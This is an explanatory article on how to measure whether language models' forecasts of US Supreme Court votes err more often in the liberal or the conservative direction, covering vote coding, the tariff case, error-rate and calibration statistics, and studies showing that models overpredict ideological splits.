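# Directional errors when language models predict US Supreme Court votes

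## What a forecast of a Supreme Court vote is, and what makes a vote liberal

Lawyers, journalists and political scientists have long tried to predict the rulings of the US Supreme Court, the country's highest court. Some now use large language models, programs that learn from very large bodies of text how to answer a written request, or prompt. A model can err in either political direction, by predicting a liberal vote when the justice casts a conservative one, or the reverse. Whether language models wrongly predict liberal votes more often than conservative ones is an open question. Answering it requires knowing what the justices vote on and having a rule for which votes are liberal.

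### How the Court votes

Most cases reach the Court when the side that lost in a lower court files a petition for a writ of certiorari, a request that the justices review the judgment. The Court refuses nearly all of these petitions. For October Term 2024, which began in October 2024, the U.S. Supreme Court's *2025 Year End Report on the Federal Judiciary* (2025) lists 3,856 filings and 73 argued cases. Four justices must vote to grant review. The two sides then submit written briefs and argue in person, and each justice votes on whether the lower court's judgment should stand.

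Affirming leaves that judgment in place, and reversing overturns it. The Court can also vacate a judgment, which cancels it and usually sends the case back to the lower court. Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2016), in *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court*, built a statistical model to predict whether the Court as a whole would affirm or reverse, and how each justice would vote. They put recusals and rulings of an unusual form in a third class, "Other", which made up 37,267 of the 243,882 votes between 1816 and 2015, about 15 percent.

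Whether a vote to reverse is liberal or conservative depends on what the lower court decided. Reversal hurts a prisoner who won there, for example, and helps one who lost. Isgur writes in *Forget Left vs. Right. Here's What Really Drives the Supreme Court* that the Court reverses in about 70 percent of cases, and that the four justices who vote to hear a case probably do so because they think the lower court got it wrong. By her count, in 2025 the Court reversed the Fifth Circuit, the most conservative federal appeals court, ten times and the liberal Ninth Circuit only four times.

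Nine justices sit on every case unless one steps aside. Republican presidents appointed six of them: Chief Justice John Roberts, Clarence Thomas, Samuel Alito, Neil Gorsuch, Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett. Democratic presidents appointed Sonia Sotomayor, Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. The same nine will probably hear the cases in the term that began in October 2026. Kruzel reported in *Conservative Supreme Court justices in spotlight after Democratic landslide* that Alito has said he will stay through the term and that Thomas has given no public sign of leaving.

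A term is a small sample. The Court has heard an average of 60 arguments a term since 2021, according to Ballotpedia's *Robe & Gavel* (2026). For the term that ended in June 2026, Supreme Court Report's *October Term 2025* counts 57 argued cases with a written opinion, or a little over 500 individual votes. The justices were unanimous in 23 of the 57. They split 6–3 in 16, and in 13 of those the six Republican appointees voted against the three Democratic appointees. The site extracts these line-ups automatically from the Court's own summaries, so a count could be off by a case or so. From 2020 to 2024, a smaller share of decisions, nearly 14 percent, divided on ideological lines, according to SCOTUSblog figures in KION's *It's a 6-3 Supreme Court* (2026).

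### How a vote gets a political label

Researchers mostly take their labels from the Supreme Court Database, which holds over two hundred pieces of information on each case the Court has decided. Harold Spaeth created it in the 1980s, and people have coded all of it by hand, as Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec (2026) note in *Appealing to Large-Language-Model-as-Judge*. A coder first identifies the case's issue, which determines the rule that applies. The rule and the winner together determine the direction of the decision. Votes in the majority get that direction as their label, and dissenting votes get the opposite one.

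The Supreme Court Database's *Decision Direction* page defines liberal and conservative votes by issue area. In criminal procedure, a vote for the person accused or convicted of a crime is liberal. In civil rights, a vote for the person claiming the right is liberal, as is a vote for affirmative action or for the woman in an abortion case. In disputes over unions and economic regulation, a liberal vote favors the union, the consumer, the injured person, the environment or the government over the business or the employer. The opposite vote in each area is conservative.

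Most of this matches ordinary usage, but there are many exceptions. A vote for a union is liberal unless the case is about union antitrust, where a vote for competition is liberal. In due process cases, a vote against the government is liberal, except when the government has taken someone's property, where a vote against the owner usually counts as liberal. In campaign spending cases, a vote for accountability and against corruption is liberal, even though someone who objects to spending limits may be making a free speech claim.

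The labels do reflect real differences among the current justices. Epstein, Martin and Nelson (2025) used them in *Provisional Data Report on the 2024 Term* to calculate how often each justice voted for the liberal side in October Term 2024, leaving out decisions whose direction the database marks as unspecifiable. The table gives their percentages.

| Justice | Party of appointing president | Liberal votes, all decisions (%) | Liberal votes, non-unanimous decisions (%) |
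|---|---|---|---|
| Jackson | Democratic | 73 | 88 |
| Sotomayor | Democratic | 71 | 84 |
| Kagan | Democratic | 64 | 72 |
| Roberts | Republican | 48 | 44 |
| Barrett | Republican | 46 | 41 |
| Gorsuch | Republican | 46 | 39 |
| Kavanaugh | Republican | 45 | 38 |
| Thomas | Republican | 34 | 19 |
| Alito | Republican | 33 | 16 |

Even Alito cast a liberal vote in a third of all decisions, and the Court as a whole reached a liberal result in 52 percent of them. A model's forecast of a liberal result is therefore not unusual in itself, even with six Republican appointees on the bench. The link between the appointing president's party and how justices vote can also change over time. In the 1954 term, according to Epstein and colleagues, Republican appointees voted liberal 69 percent of the time in divided cases, compared with 57 percent for Democratic appointees.

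Some cases have no label, and others have two. The database enters "unspecifiable" for boundary disputes between states and for questions with no conventional liberal side. The page gives the legislative veto, which lets Congress override an executive decision, as an example of such a question, but further down it lists the legislative veto as conservative. A single case can also raise two issues that point in opposite directions. In a 1974 case, a Colorado health inspector had entered a company's land without a warrant to check its smoke, and the Court found no violation of the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches. That decision is conservative if the case is classified as a search case and liberal if it is classified as an environmental one.

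A more worrying problem is that coders know who won. *Confirmation Bias in the United States Supreme Court Judicial Database* reports evidence from a sample of comparable cases that coders chose issue codes partly based on the outcome and the Court's known preferences. Since the issue code determines the direction, a conservative Court's rulings could be coded as more conservative than they would be by someone who had not seen the result. This also affects any analysis that sorts forecasting errors by direction, because the same codes determine the direction of each error.

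Labeling decisions as liberal is still difficult when a language model does it. Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec had a model extract facts from appeals court opinions, then applied written rules to those facts, because they did not want to rely on the model's everyday sense of "liberal". Their labels matched those of human coders only about 80 percent of the time, though that was well above an earlier machine-learning attempt.

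### The tariff case

*Learning Resources v. Trump* shows how much the choice of rule can matter. President Trump had imposed broad tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets the President "regulate" importation in an emergency. Businesses, including two educational toy companies from the Chicago area, challenged the tariffs (Education Week, 2026). The justices heard argument on 5 November 2025 and held on 20 February 2026, by six votes to three, that the law does not authorise tariffs (U.S. Supreme Court, *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, 2026).

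Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett voted against the tariffs together with Sotomayor, Kagan and Jackson. Thomas, Alito and Kavanaugh dissented. Isgur notes that Gorsuch and Kavanaugh, both Trump appointees, had taken the opposite positions in the earlier *Trump v. Illinois*, on the President's use of the National Guard, where Kavanaugh voted against the President and Gorsuch for him. No other justice switched sides between the two cases.

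Even "affirm or reverse" fits this case badly, because the Court decided two companion cases together and reached a different judgment in each. It affirmed the judgment in *Trump v. V.O.S. Selections* but vacated the one in *Learning Resources*, the case the ruling is named after, because the toy companies had sued in a court without jurisdiction, as Legalytics' *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* explains. A forecaster who said "affirm" could have been right about the tariffs but wrong about the judgment in *Learning Resources*.

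As of late July 2026, the Supreme Court Database had not labeled the decision, because its latest release, from September 2025, stopped at the 2024 term. The database's published rules allow more than one possible label. The table applies four of those rules, plus a rule of thumb closer to newspaper usage.

| Rule | The liberal side | A vote against the tariffs | Justices who voted liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
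| Federal taxation | The United States, against the taxpayer | Conservative | Thomas, Alito, Kavanaugh |
| Economic activity | The government, against business | Conservative | Thomas, Alito, Kavanaugh |
| Disputes between President and Congress | The President | Conservative | Thomas, Alito, Kavanaugh |
| Judicial power | Court review of administrative action | Liberal | The other six |
| Rule of thumb, not in the database | Whichever side the three Democratic appointees take | Liberal | The other six |

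There is a good argument for using the taxation rule, because Roberts's opinion for the Court treats tariffs as a branch of the taxing power. But that rule makes Alito's vote for President Trump's tariffs liberal and Sotomayor's vote against them conservative, which few newspaper readers would accept. The judicial-power rule gives more familiar labels but fits the dispute less well, because the Court had to decide what a statute means, not whether courts may review what the executive does. The economic rules conflict with each other, because the same list counts both votes for the government and votes for the "economic underdog" as liberal, and here a toy company was suing the government.

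Suppose a model had forecast a bloc vote, with all six Republican appointees for the President and all three Democratic appointees against him. It would have predicted the 6–3 split correctly but picked the wrong winner. It would have been right about six justices and wrong about Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett. Under the taxation rule those three mistakes are liberal errors, because the model predicted votes for the United States and the justices voted for the taxpayer. Under the judicial-power rule the same three mistakes are conservative errors.

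### Predicting the Court and deciding the case

Two prompts about the tariff case can look alike and ask for quite different things. Here is one that somebody might have written in December 2025:

> The Supreme Court has heard argument on whether the International Emergency Economic Powers Act allows the President to impose tariffs. Will Justice Gorsuch vote that it does?

And here is another:

> Does the International Emergency Economic Powers Act allow the President to impose tariffs? Decide the question as a judge would, and give your reasons.

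The first is a forecast question. It had no known answer in December, but it acquired one on 20 February, when Gorsuch voted that the Act does not allow tariffs. A model that said he would vote the other way was wrong, however good its legal reasoning. (A model that learned of the ruling before it answered would not be forecasting at all.)

The second is a judging question, which the Court's ruling does not settle in the same way. Kavanaugh wrote a 63-page dissent defending the tariffs, joined by Thomas and Alito. A model that reaches Kavanaugh's conclusion disagrees with the Court but has not made a factual mistake, and a lawyer who thinks the dissent is correct would say it has made no mistake at all. Agreeing with the Court also does not show that a model can predict how the justices will vote. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires a President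 who claims a power of great economic or political weight to point to clear permission from Congress. Kagan, joined by Sotomayor and Jackson, reached the same result without it. A model could use Kagan's reasoning to reach the Court's result and still fail to predict Gorsuch's vote.

A prompt such as "You are Justice Gorsuch. How do you rule?" is worded as a request to decide a case, but a researcher who scores the answer against Gorsuch's real vote is using it as a forecast.

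A political tilt means something different when a model forecasts votes than when it decides cases itself. If a model mostly favours the liberal side when deciding cases, that is a finding about its own answers, and people can disagree about whether it is a fault. If its forecasts err mostly in the liberal direction, it has made factual errors, but their cause is unclear. The model may be forecasting badly, perhaps because it has a mistaken picture of the justices, or a preference of its own may be affecting the forecasts. Bad forecasting could also produce lopsided errors without any tilt if the justices cast more conservative votes than liberal ones, because the model would then have more conservative votes to miss.

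Asking the same model both to forecast a justice's vote and to say how it would rule itself helps a little in explaining wrong forecasts. If a model wrongly predicted that Kavanaugh would vote against the tariffs, and would also have struck them down itself, its own view may have influenced the forecast. But if it would have upheld them, its own view doesn't explain the error, and a mistaken idea of Kavanaugh is the more likely cause.

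## How to measure a lean in the errors

Researchers must show that a model's wrong forecasts lean liberal before they can explain why, and they cannot show this just by counting the errors on each side.

### The error table

Once a justice has voted, a forecast of that vote lands in one of four cells.

| | Justice votes conservative | Justice votes liberal |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast: conservative | Correct | Conservative error |
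| Forecast: liberal | Liberal error | Correct |

A model can make a liberal error only on a conservative vote, so the liberal error rate is the number of liberal errors divided by the number of conservative votes. The conservative error rate is the number of conservative errors divided by the number of liberal votes. A directional lean is a difference between these two rates.

In an invented example, the justices cast 300 conservative votes and 200 liberal ones. An even-handed forecaster mispredicts 25 percent of each, while a lopsided forecaster mispredicts 30 percent of the conservative votes and 15 percent of the liberal ones.

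| | Even-handed forecaster | Lopsided forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal errors, out of 300 conservative votes | 75 (25%) | 90 (30%) |
| Conservative errors, out of 200 liberal votes | 50 (25%) | 30 (15%) |
| Total forecasts of a liberal vote | 225 | 260 |
| Correct forecasts, out of 500 | 375 (75%) | 380 (76%) |

The even-handed forecaster mispredicts conservative and liberal votes at the same rate, but three in five of its errors favor the liberal side because there were more conservative votes to predict. The lopsided forecaster does lean liberal, since it is twice as likely to mispredict a conservative vote as a liberal one. It is also slightly more accurate than the even-handed forecaster, so accuracy alone would not reveal the lean.

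The effect of this arithmetic depends on which votes are pooled. The liberal share of all nine justices' votes in October Term 2024 was about 51 percent, based on an average of the percentages that Epstein and colleagues calculated. In a pool that balanced, equal error rates give nearly equal counts of liberal and conservative errors, so the arithmetic can't explain much of a gap between them. But the liberal share falls to about 42 percent for the six Republican appointees, and to about 33 percent for their votes in divided cases. An analyst who looked only at those six justices' votes in divided cases would find about two liberal errors for every conservative one, even from a forecaster with no lean.

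### Separating skill from readiness

An error table mixes two things together: how well the forecaster tells liberal votes from conservative ones, and which way it goes when it can't tell. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, gives each its own number. Treat a liberal vote as the signal. The hit rate H is the share of liberal votes that the forecaster correctly calls liberal. The false-alarm rate F is the share of conservative votes that it wrongly calls liberal, which is just the liberal error rate under another name. The sensitivity d′ and the criterion c are then

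d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.75) is about 0.67 and z(0.25) is about −0.67.

The formulas describe a forecaster that scores each upcoming vote by how liberal it looks and forecasts a liberal vote whenever the score passes a cutoff. Votes that turn out liberal have a higher average score than votes that turn out conservative. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is d′, and c is the position of the cutoff relative to their midpoint. If c is negative, the cutoff is below the midpoint, and the forecaster predicts a liberal vote in doubtful cases.

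For the even-handed forecaster, H is 0.75 and F is 0.25, so d′ is about 1.35 and c is 0. For the lopsided forecaster, H is 0.85 and F is 0.30. The z values are about 1.04 and −0.52, so d′ is about 1.56 and c is about −0.26. The lopsided forecaster is therefore better at telling liberal votes from conservative ones, but it calls too many doubtful votes liberal. With the same d′ and a cutoff at the midpoint, it would get about 78 percent of the votes right instead of 76.

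Both d′ and c rely on the assumption that the two sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, and there is no particular reason to think a language model's forecasts do. They also can't always be calculated, because z has no finite value at 0 or 1. If a model forecasts a conservative vote from Alito in every case, H and F are both 0 for him, and neither measure is defined. Analysts usually add a small amount to each cell to avoid this, but with only 60 or so votes per justice, the size of that amount can noticeably change the result. The two error rates can be calculated without this adjustment, so a study should report them whether or not it also reports d′ and c.

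### The most accurate forecaster favors the commoner side

An unbiased forecaster that maximizes accuracy would not aim for equal error rates (c = 0). If conservative votes are more common, a doubtful vote is more likely to be conservative, so the forecaster would predict a conservative vote.

In the invented example, the most accurate cutoff for a forecaster with a d′ of 1.35 is c = ln(300/200)/1.35, or about 0.30. The forecaster would miss about 16 percent of the conservative votes (roughly 49 liberal errors) and 35 percent of the liberal votes (roughly 71 conservative errors). Its accuracy would rise only from 75 to 76 percent, but its errors would now lean clearly conservative. A forecaster with no information except that 60 percent of votes are conservative would be most accurate if it always predicted a conservative vote, and all its errors would then be conservative.

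Two statistical forecasters of the Court show roughly this pattern when predicting whether justices vote to affirm or reverse. Katz and colleagues trained their model on the Court's whole history, in which votes to reverse are the minority, and it missed 52 percent of those votes but 16 percent of the others. Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, trained a language model on the terms from 2010 to 2023, when reversal was the norm, and tested it on October Term 2024. It missed 39 percent of the votes to affirm and 19 percent of the votes to reverse. These differences are not evidence that either model is biased for or against lower courts.

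A good forecaster should lean toward whichever direction is more common in the pool of votes. A liberal lean is therefore harder to justify when most of the votes are conservative, but some liberal lean improves accuracy when most are liberal, as the votes of Sotomayor, Kagan and Jackson are. For this reason, it makes sense to calculate the error rates for each justice as well as for the Court.

Another test is whether the forecaster predicts the correct number of liberal votes. To pass, it must make as many liberal errors as conservative ones, which requires unequal error rates unless the pool is evenly split. The even-handed forecaster fails because it predicts 225 liberal votes when there were 200. Stiglitz's model nearly passes the equivalent test for reversal, since his published rates imply about 67 missed votes to affirm and 62 missed votes to reverse.

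The errors are no longer balanced once the votes are added up into case outcomes. By the same calculation, the model missed eight of the 15 affirmances and two of the 41 reversals. When most of the nine forecasts in a case lean slightly the same way, the forecast majority does too, so a mild lean in votes can become a large one in outcomes. Researchers who report a lean should state whether they measured it in votes or in outcomes.

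I don't think any of these benchmarks suits every purpose. Equal error rates seem the most natural for testing whether a model treats the two sides alike, but unequal rates don't prove a political preference.

### Betting on reversal can look like a liberal lean

A forecaster can also acquire a lean without distinguishing liberals from conservatives at all, by assuming that the Court will overturn whatever it reviews. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the Court decides 100 cases. Sixty come from conservative rulings below and 40 from liberal ones, and the Court reverses 65 percent of each. The reversal baseline, which forecasts reversal every time, gives these results:

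| Ruling below | What the Court does | Outcome | Cases | Errors by the reversal baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | Reverses | Liberal | 39 | 0 |
| Conservative | Affirms | Conservative | 21 | 21 liberal errors |
| Liberal | Reverses | Conservative | 26 | 0 |
| Liberal | Affirms | Liberal | 14 | 14 conservative errors |

The rule therefore makes 21 liberal errors and 14 conservative ones. Converting these counts to rates does not help, because the rule misses 45 percent of conservative outcomes (21 of 47) and 26 percent of liberal ones (14 of 53). Its criterion is about −0.25, almost the same as the lopsided forecaster's.

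The table also shows how to distinguish a real ideological lean from one that only reflects a tendency to predict reversal. The reversal baseline misses every affirmance and no reversals, whichever way the ruling below went. A model that leaned liberal would miss affirmances of conservative rulings more often than affirmances of liberal ones. Among reversals, it would more often miss those that overturned a liberal ruling. Splitting the errors this way takes little extra work, since the Supreme Court Database records the direction of the lower court's decision, which Katz and colleagues used as an input to their model.

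Reversal has not always been the more likely outcome. Katz and colleagues count reversals in 11,291 of 28,009 cases from 1816 to 2015, or 40 percent. Over the last 35 terms of that period, the Court reversed in 63 percent of cases, and 57 percent of the justices' votes were to reverse. Ballotpedia's *SCOTUS case reversal rates* puts the rate at 71.4 percent of decisions since October Term 2007, ranging from 62.7 percent in the 2011 term to 81.8 percent in the 2021 term. The rate for October Term 2024 was 74.6 percent.

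The baseline is less accurate for votes than for cases, because dissenters in a reversal usually want to affirm. According to Stiglitz, always forecasting reversal in October Term 2024 would have correctly predicted 73 percent of cases but only 65 percent of votes. The baseline may have been less accurate the following term. Overley (2026), in *After Tense Terms, Hints Of High Court Harmony With Circuits*, reported that the justices found fault with circuit judges' rulings less often than in the preceding terms. According to Texas Lawbook, the Court still reversed or vacated eight of the Fifth Circuit's 12 cases that term, while three were affirmed and one was dismissed.

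A model that tends to forecast reversal can look liberal or conservative depending on which courts the cases come from. In October Term 2020, the liberal Ninth Circuit supplied the most cases, with 16 of Ballotpedia's 69. In October Term 2024, the conservative Fifth Circuit supplied the most, with 13, while the Ninth had four decisions. A circuit's reputation is a poor guide to any single ruling. But if most of the rulings under review were liberal, and the Court reversed liberal and conservative rulings equally often, a model that always forecast reversal would make mainly conservative errors. The same model could then appear to shift from right to left between terms without having changed.

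Language models can also tend to predict reversal. In October Term 2024 the Court affirmed unanimously in six of Stiglitz's cases, and his model forecast only one of them correctly. He suspects that the model predicts the Court's usual outcome, reversal, when a case gives it little information. He considers this a sensible strategy, and it probably is, but anyone checking such a model for a political lean has to account for this tendency first.

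### Using the model's probabilities

Yes-or-no forecasts omit how sure the forecaster was, so a vote given a 51 percent chance of being liberal counts the same as one given a 95 percent chance. If a model gives probabilities, an analyst can check its calibration, meaning whether those probabilities match what happens. If a calibrated model gives each of a set of votes a 70 percent chance of being liberal, about 70 percent of them should turn out liberal.

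Measuring calibration avoids much of the problem caused by one side being more common. Suppose a forecaster's only information is that 60 percent of votes are conservative. If it has to pick a side, it always picks conservative and misses every liberal vote. If it can give a probability instead, it can answer "40 percent liberal" each time, which is perfectly calibrated and shows no lean, though it isn't very useful.

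A model's probabilities lean liberal if they overstate the chance of a liberal vote across the scale. For example, votes given a 70 percent chance of being liberal might turn out liberal 60 percent of the time, and votes given a 30 percent chance only 20 percent of the time. An overconfident model's probabilities are too extreme in both directions, so they need not favor either side. Votes it forecasts at 90 percent might turn out liberal 75 percent of the time, and votes it forecasts at 10 percent might do so 25 percent of the time.

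The usual summary scores don't show which way a model's errors lean. The Brier score averages the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, counted as 1 or 0. The expected calibration error sorts forecasts into bins by probability and averages the absolute gap between each bin's average forecast and how often the outcome occurred. Squaring and taking absolute values both remove the sign, which shows the direction of a lean. Stiglitz reports a Brier score of 0.17 and an expected calibration error of 0.058 for his model's vote forecasts, against a Brier score of 0.35 for always forecasting reversal with certainty. The model is well calibrated by these scores, but they measure forecasts of reversal, and a model can be perfectly calibrated on reversal while leaning liberal.

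A model's errors can lean liberal yet cancel out when an analyst checks only how often the justices reverse. Suppose a model gives each of 100 votes a 70 percent chance of being a vote to reverse. Half of the votes concern conservative lower-court rulings, and 30 of those 50 are to reverse. The other half concern liberal rulings, and 40 of those 50 are to reverse. In total, 70 of the 100 votes are to reverse, as forecast. But a vote to reverse a conservative ruling is a liberal vote, so for those rulings the model forecast a 70 percent chance of a liberal vote, and only 60 percent were liberal. For the liberal rulings, where a liberal vote is a vote to affirm, it forecast a 30 percent chance, and only 20 percent were liberal. The model overstated the chance of a liberal vote by ten percentage points in both halves.

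A model's lean is the average forecast probability of a liberal vote minus the actual share of liberal votes, so a positive result indicates a liberal lean and a negative result a conservative one. It should be reported for each justice as well as for the whole Court, because a model that overestimates Roberts's chance of voting liberal and underestimates Jackson's might seem to have no lean overall. This method requires meaningful probabilities, which a model that answers only "affirm" or "reverse" doesn't supply. A researcher can ask the model for a percentage, or repeat the question many times and count the answers, but the two approaches may well give different results.

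### Nine votes are not nine independent tests

A term of 60 cases gives up to 540 votes, but the votes within a case are not independent. They depend on the same facts, the same statute and often the same argument, and the justices often agree. Truscott and Feldman (2025), in *Final Stat Pack for the 2024-25 term*, found that 42 percent of decisions that term were unanimous, close to the average of 44.5 percent since the 2005 term. Alito and Thomas were on the same side in 97 percent of cases, and Jackson and Sotomayor in 94 percent. A model that misreads a unanimous case can make nine errors in the same direction, which together are closer to one piece of evidence than to nine.

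There is a standard correction for this. If each case has m votes, and the correlation between errors in the same case is ρ, then n votes carry about as much information as

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With nine votes per case and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 8 × 0.5 = 5. The 540 votes are then worth about 108.

The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption. A correlation of 0.2 would leave the equivalent of about 208 independent votes, and one of 0.8 only about 73. Stiglitz's results suggest that the correlation is below 1, at least for his model. On the 23 unanimous cases, it got 87 percent of the outcomes right but only 75 percent of the votes. If it had always forecast all nine votes together, those two figures would be the same. Errors would cluster differently in a model that relies more on bloc forecasts, so each study needs its own estimate of the correlation.

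The correction can determine whether a lean is believable. The lopsided forecaster has a gap of 15 percentage points between its two error rates. If its 500 votes were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for that gap would run from about 8 to 22 points, which would be strong evidence of a lean. If the votes carry only a fifth as much information as independent votes would, the interval runs from about −1 to 31 points, which includes zero. One term of votes is probably enough to detect only a very large lean.

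Using more terms would narrow the interval. *Crowdsourcing accurately and robustly predicts Supreme Court decisions* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2017) covers 425 cases from six terms, with forecasts of the justices' votes made by people in an online tournament. With that many cases and the same rough correction, the interval for a 15-point gap would be about 9 to 21 points. But a language model's training data may include accounts of old decisions, a problem known as leakage. The tournament avoided this because its players made their predictions before the rulings came out. To get six terms without leakage, a researcher would have to keep testing a language model for six years, or use one whose training stopped long ago.

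Asking the model about each case 20 times gives a steadier estimate of its forecast, but there are still only 60 cases. Testing ten models on the same term doesn't solve this problem either, because they may all get the same cases wrong.

Resampling gives a safer interval than the formula. The analyst draws whole cases at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original sample, recalculates the lean, and repeats this a few thousand times. The spread of the results shows how much the lean depends on which cases were sampled. This method doesn't require guessing the correlation, and it accounts for divided cases contributing votes to both error rates. It still treats different cases as independent, which is doubtful for companion cases like the two tariff challenges.

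### What a study has to publish

A study should report at least the four numbers in the error table. Readers can use them to work out both error rates, as well as d′ and c, which they can't do from an accuracy figure. To let readers also rule out the reversal baseline and calculate a valid interval, the study has to release a file with one row for each justice in each case, giving the forecast, its probability if there is one, the actual vote, and the direction of the ruling below.

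The file should also list the cases that the study left out, and why. Sources differ on how many cases they count in a term. For October Term 2024, Ballotpedia calculates its reversal rate from 63 decisions, Truscott and Feldman's scorecard of federal circuits has 59, and Stiglitz tested his model on 56 cases. For October Term 2025, Fritze (2026), in *Takeaways from a divisive Supreme Court term that expanded Trump’s power*, counts 58 merits cases, one more than Supreme Court Report. A few cases can matter when the whole lean may rest on ten or twenty. Questions that the model refused to answer can matter too, because they may not be a random selection.

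Each row also needs its liberal or conservative label, the coding rule, and the database release the label came from. If a language model assigned the labels, the study should report how often it agreed with human coders. Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec found disagreement on about one label in five. If that share of labels were wrong at random in the invented example, the lopsided forecaster's 15-point gap would shrink to about 8 points, so random labeling errors can hide a real lean. Labeling errors that run mostly in one direction could create a lean where there is none.

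Readers need the exact prompt, the documents supplied with it, the model's version, the date of each forecast and the model's training cutoff date. To test whether the model's own preference is responsible for the lean, researchers also need the model's answers to the judging question in the same cases.

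## General-purpose models forecasting real cases

Several researchers, lawyers and journalists have tested how well general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, forecast Supreme Court cases. Nobody trained these models specifically on the justices' voting records. There seems to be no published count of the models' liberal and conservative errors, and only a few tests include a forecast for each justice. The most consistent finding is instead that the models make too many bloc forecasts, in which the six Republican appointees vote one way and the three Democratic appointees the other.

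### Four models on the 2025 term

In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) had four models forecast every argued merits case of October Term 2025. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4. The companies had released all four before the term began, so the models can't have learned the rulings in their original training. A model with web search could still have looked up an already published ruling. The abstract doesn't address this possibility or include prompts, input documents or accuracy figures.

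They report that the models predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well, but that the usual performance metrics overstated this ability. Much of the accuracy on individual justices came from the Court's ordinary ideological alignment, not from analysis of the case. The models also systematically forecast too many ideologically divided decisions, especially in politically prominent cases that the Court resolved on narrow, often technical grounds.

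A model that made a bloc forecast in every case would predict conservative votes from the Republican appointees and liberal votes from the Democratic appointees. By a rough calculation from Epstein and colleagues' percentages for October Term 2024, it would have correctly predicted about 62 percent of all votes and 72 percent of votes in divided cases. It would have picked the winning side only 48 percent of the time, because the Court reached a liberal result in 52 percent of decisions. A model could therefore get well over half of the votes right without knowing anything about the cases, so Stillwell and Harrington's warning about metrics seems justified.

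Accuracy also depends heavily on the term. Players of FantasySCOTUS, an online game for predicting the Court, collectively got 94.74 percent of October Term 2025's 57 cases right, up from 76.36 percent a term earlier, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Congratulations To Kirill Muzyka, Repeat Chief Justice of FantasySCOTUS for OT 2025* (2026). A language model's high score on the same cases might only mean that the cases were easy. The models predicted too many divided votes, which is more striking because people found the term unusually predictable. By Supreme Court Report's count, the justices divided into the two blocs in only 13 of the 57 cases.

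Feldman (2026), in *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?*, counts 495 individual votes in the term's 56 signed decisions. Each of the four models could therefore err on about 495 votes, which would be enough for a decent first estimate of a directional lean. But a finding that models forecast too much division doesn't show the direction of their errors.

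### The missing unanimous cases

Isgur found the same problem in an informal test on the previous term, October Term 2024. She gave "a popular AI model" the briefs from each case and compared the splits it forecast with the real ones. The last row of the table is the remainder after subtracting her figures from 100.

| Result | Forecast by the model (%) | Actual decisions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 21 | 42 |
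| 6–3 | 42 | 15 |
| Any other split | 37 | 43 |

In a term of about 60 cases, these figures amount to roughly 13 unanimous forecasts and 25 unanimous decisions, so the model must have forecast a divided Court in at least 12 cases where the justices all agreed. Isgur adds that when a case had any political aspect, the model tended to predict a 6–3 split along ideological lines.

This test is limited evidence. Isgur doesn't name the model or give the prompt, the date or the number of runs. She calls language models "notoriously bad" at predicting outcomes, but her figures concern the size of the majority, and a model could get that wrong in every case and still predict every winner. She also gives only totals, so readers can't check which cases the model got wrong or which justices it misjudged.

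Leakage is unlikely to have created the gap between the forecast and real distributions of splits, though it could be making the gap look smaller. If the model's training data had covered the decisions, its forecasts should have moved closer to the real distribution. Stillwell and Harrington also found that four named models forecast too many divided decisions in a different term, so the problem is probably real.

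Isgur attributes the excess to models repeating what people write about the Court. She cites a study which found that words such as "Democrat", "Republican", "liberal" and "conservative" tripled in media coverage of the Court between 1980 and 2023. A model trained on this coverage might well predict that the justices will behave like members of Congress. That fits Stillwell and Harrington's finding that the excess is greatest in politically prominent cases, which also get the most coverage. But Isgur didn't test her explanation. Researchers could do so by comparing equally ideological cases that received very different amounts of press attention, to see whether the excess is smaller in those with less coverage.

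Models may also correctly detect a disagreement but misjudge how it will affect the votes. Smith's *No judicial drones* describes an example from SCOTUSbot, a forecasting tool that The Economist built from a language model. In one case the tool predicted a 6–3 ideological split, but the predicted dissenters instead wrote separate concurring opinions, which agreed about who should win but gave different or additional reasons. The tool seems to have detected that these justices saw the case differently and treated this as a sign that they would vote differently too.

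Oral argument can mislead in a similar way. Kirill Muzyka, who won FantasySCOTUS in the last two terms, told The Volokh Conspiracy that Alito can be very aggressive toward criminal defendants at argument and then join a unanimous decision without writing separately. He gave *Abouammo* and *Ellingburg* as examples from October Term 2025. A model that predicted Alito's votes from his questions might have forecast a dissent in both.

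### How an uncertain forecaster ends up predicting blocs

A model can forecast bloc voting too often without having a mistaken picture of the Court, if it is uncertain and is asked about one justice at a time.

Predicting each justice's most likely vote can produce a split between the blocs even when the forecaster considers a split the least likely result. In a hypothetical case, a forecaster gives a 35 percent chance to a unanimous liberal decision, 35 percent to a unanimous conservative one, and 30 percent to a split between the blocs. Each Republican appointee then has a 65 percent chance of voting conservative, because that happens in both a unanimous conservative decision and a split. Each Democratic appointee likewise has a 65 percent chance of voting liberal, so the most likely individual votes form a split.

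| Forecast | Average number of votes right, out of nine | Chance of getting all nine right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bloc split | 5.85 | 30 |
| Unanimous conservative | 4.95 | 35 |
| Unanimous liberal | 4.05 | 35 |

Forecasting a bloc split maximizes the expected number of correct votes. When these are the only three possible results, this is true whenever neither kind of unanimous decision has a probability above one half. Over 100 cases like this one, the forecaster would predict a bloc split every time, but only about 30 would occur. It would appear to overestimate how often justices vote along party lines, even though its probabilities were perfectly accurate.

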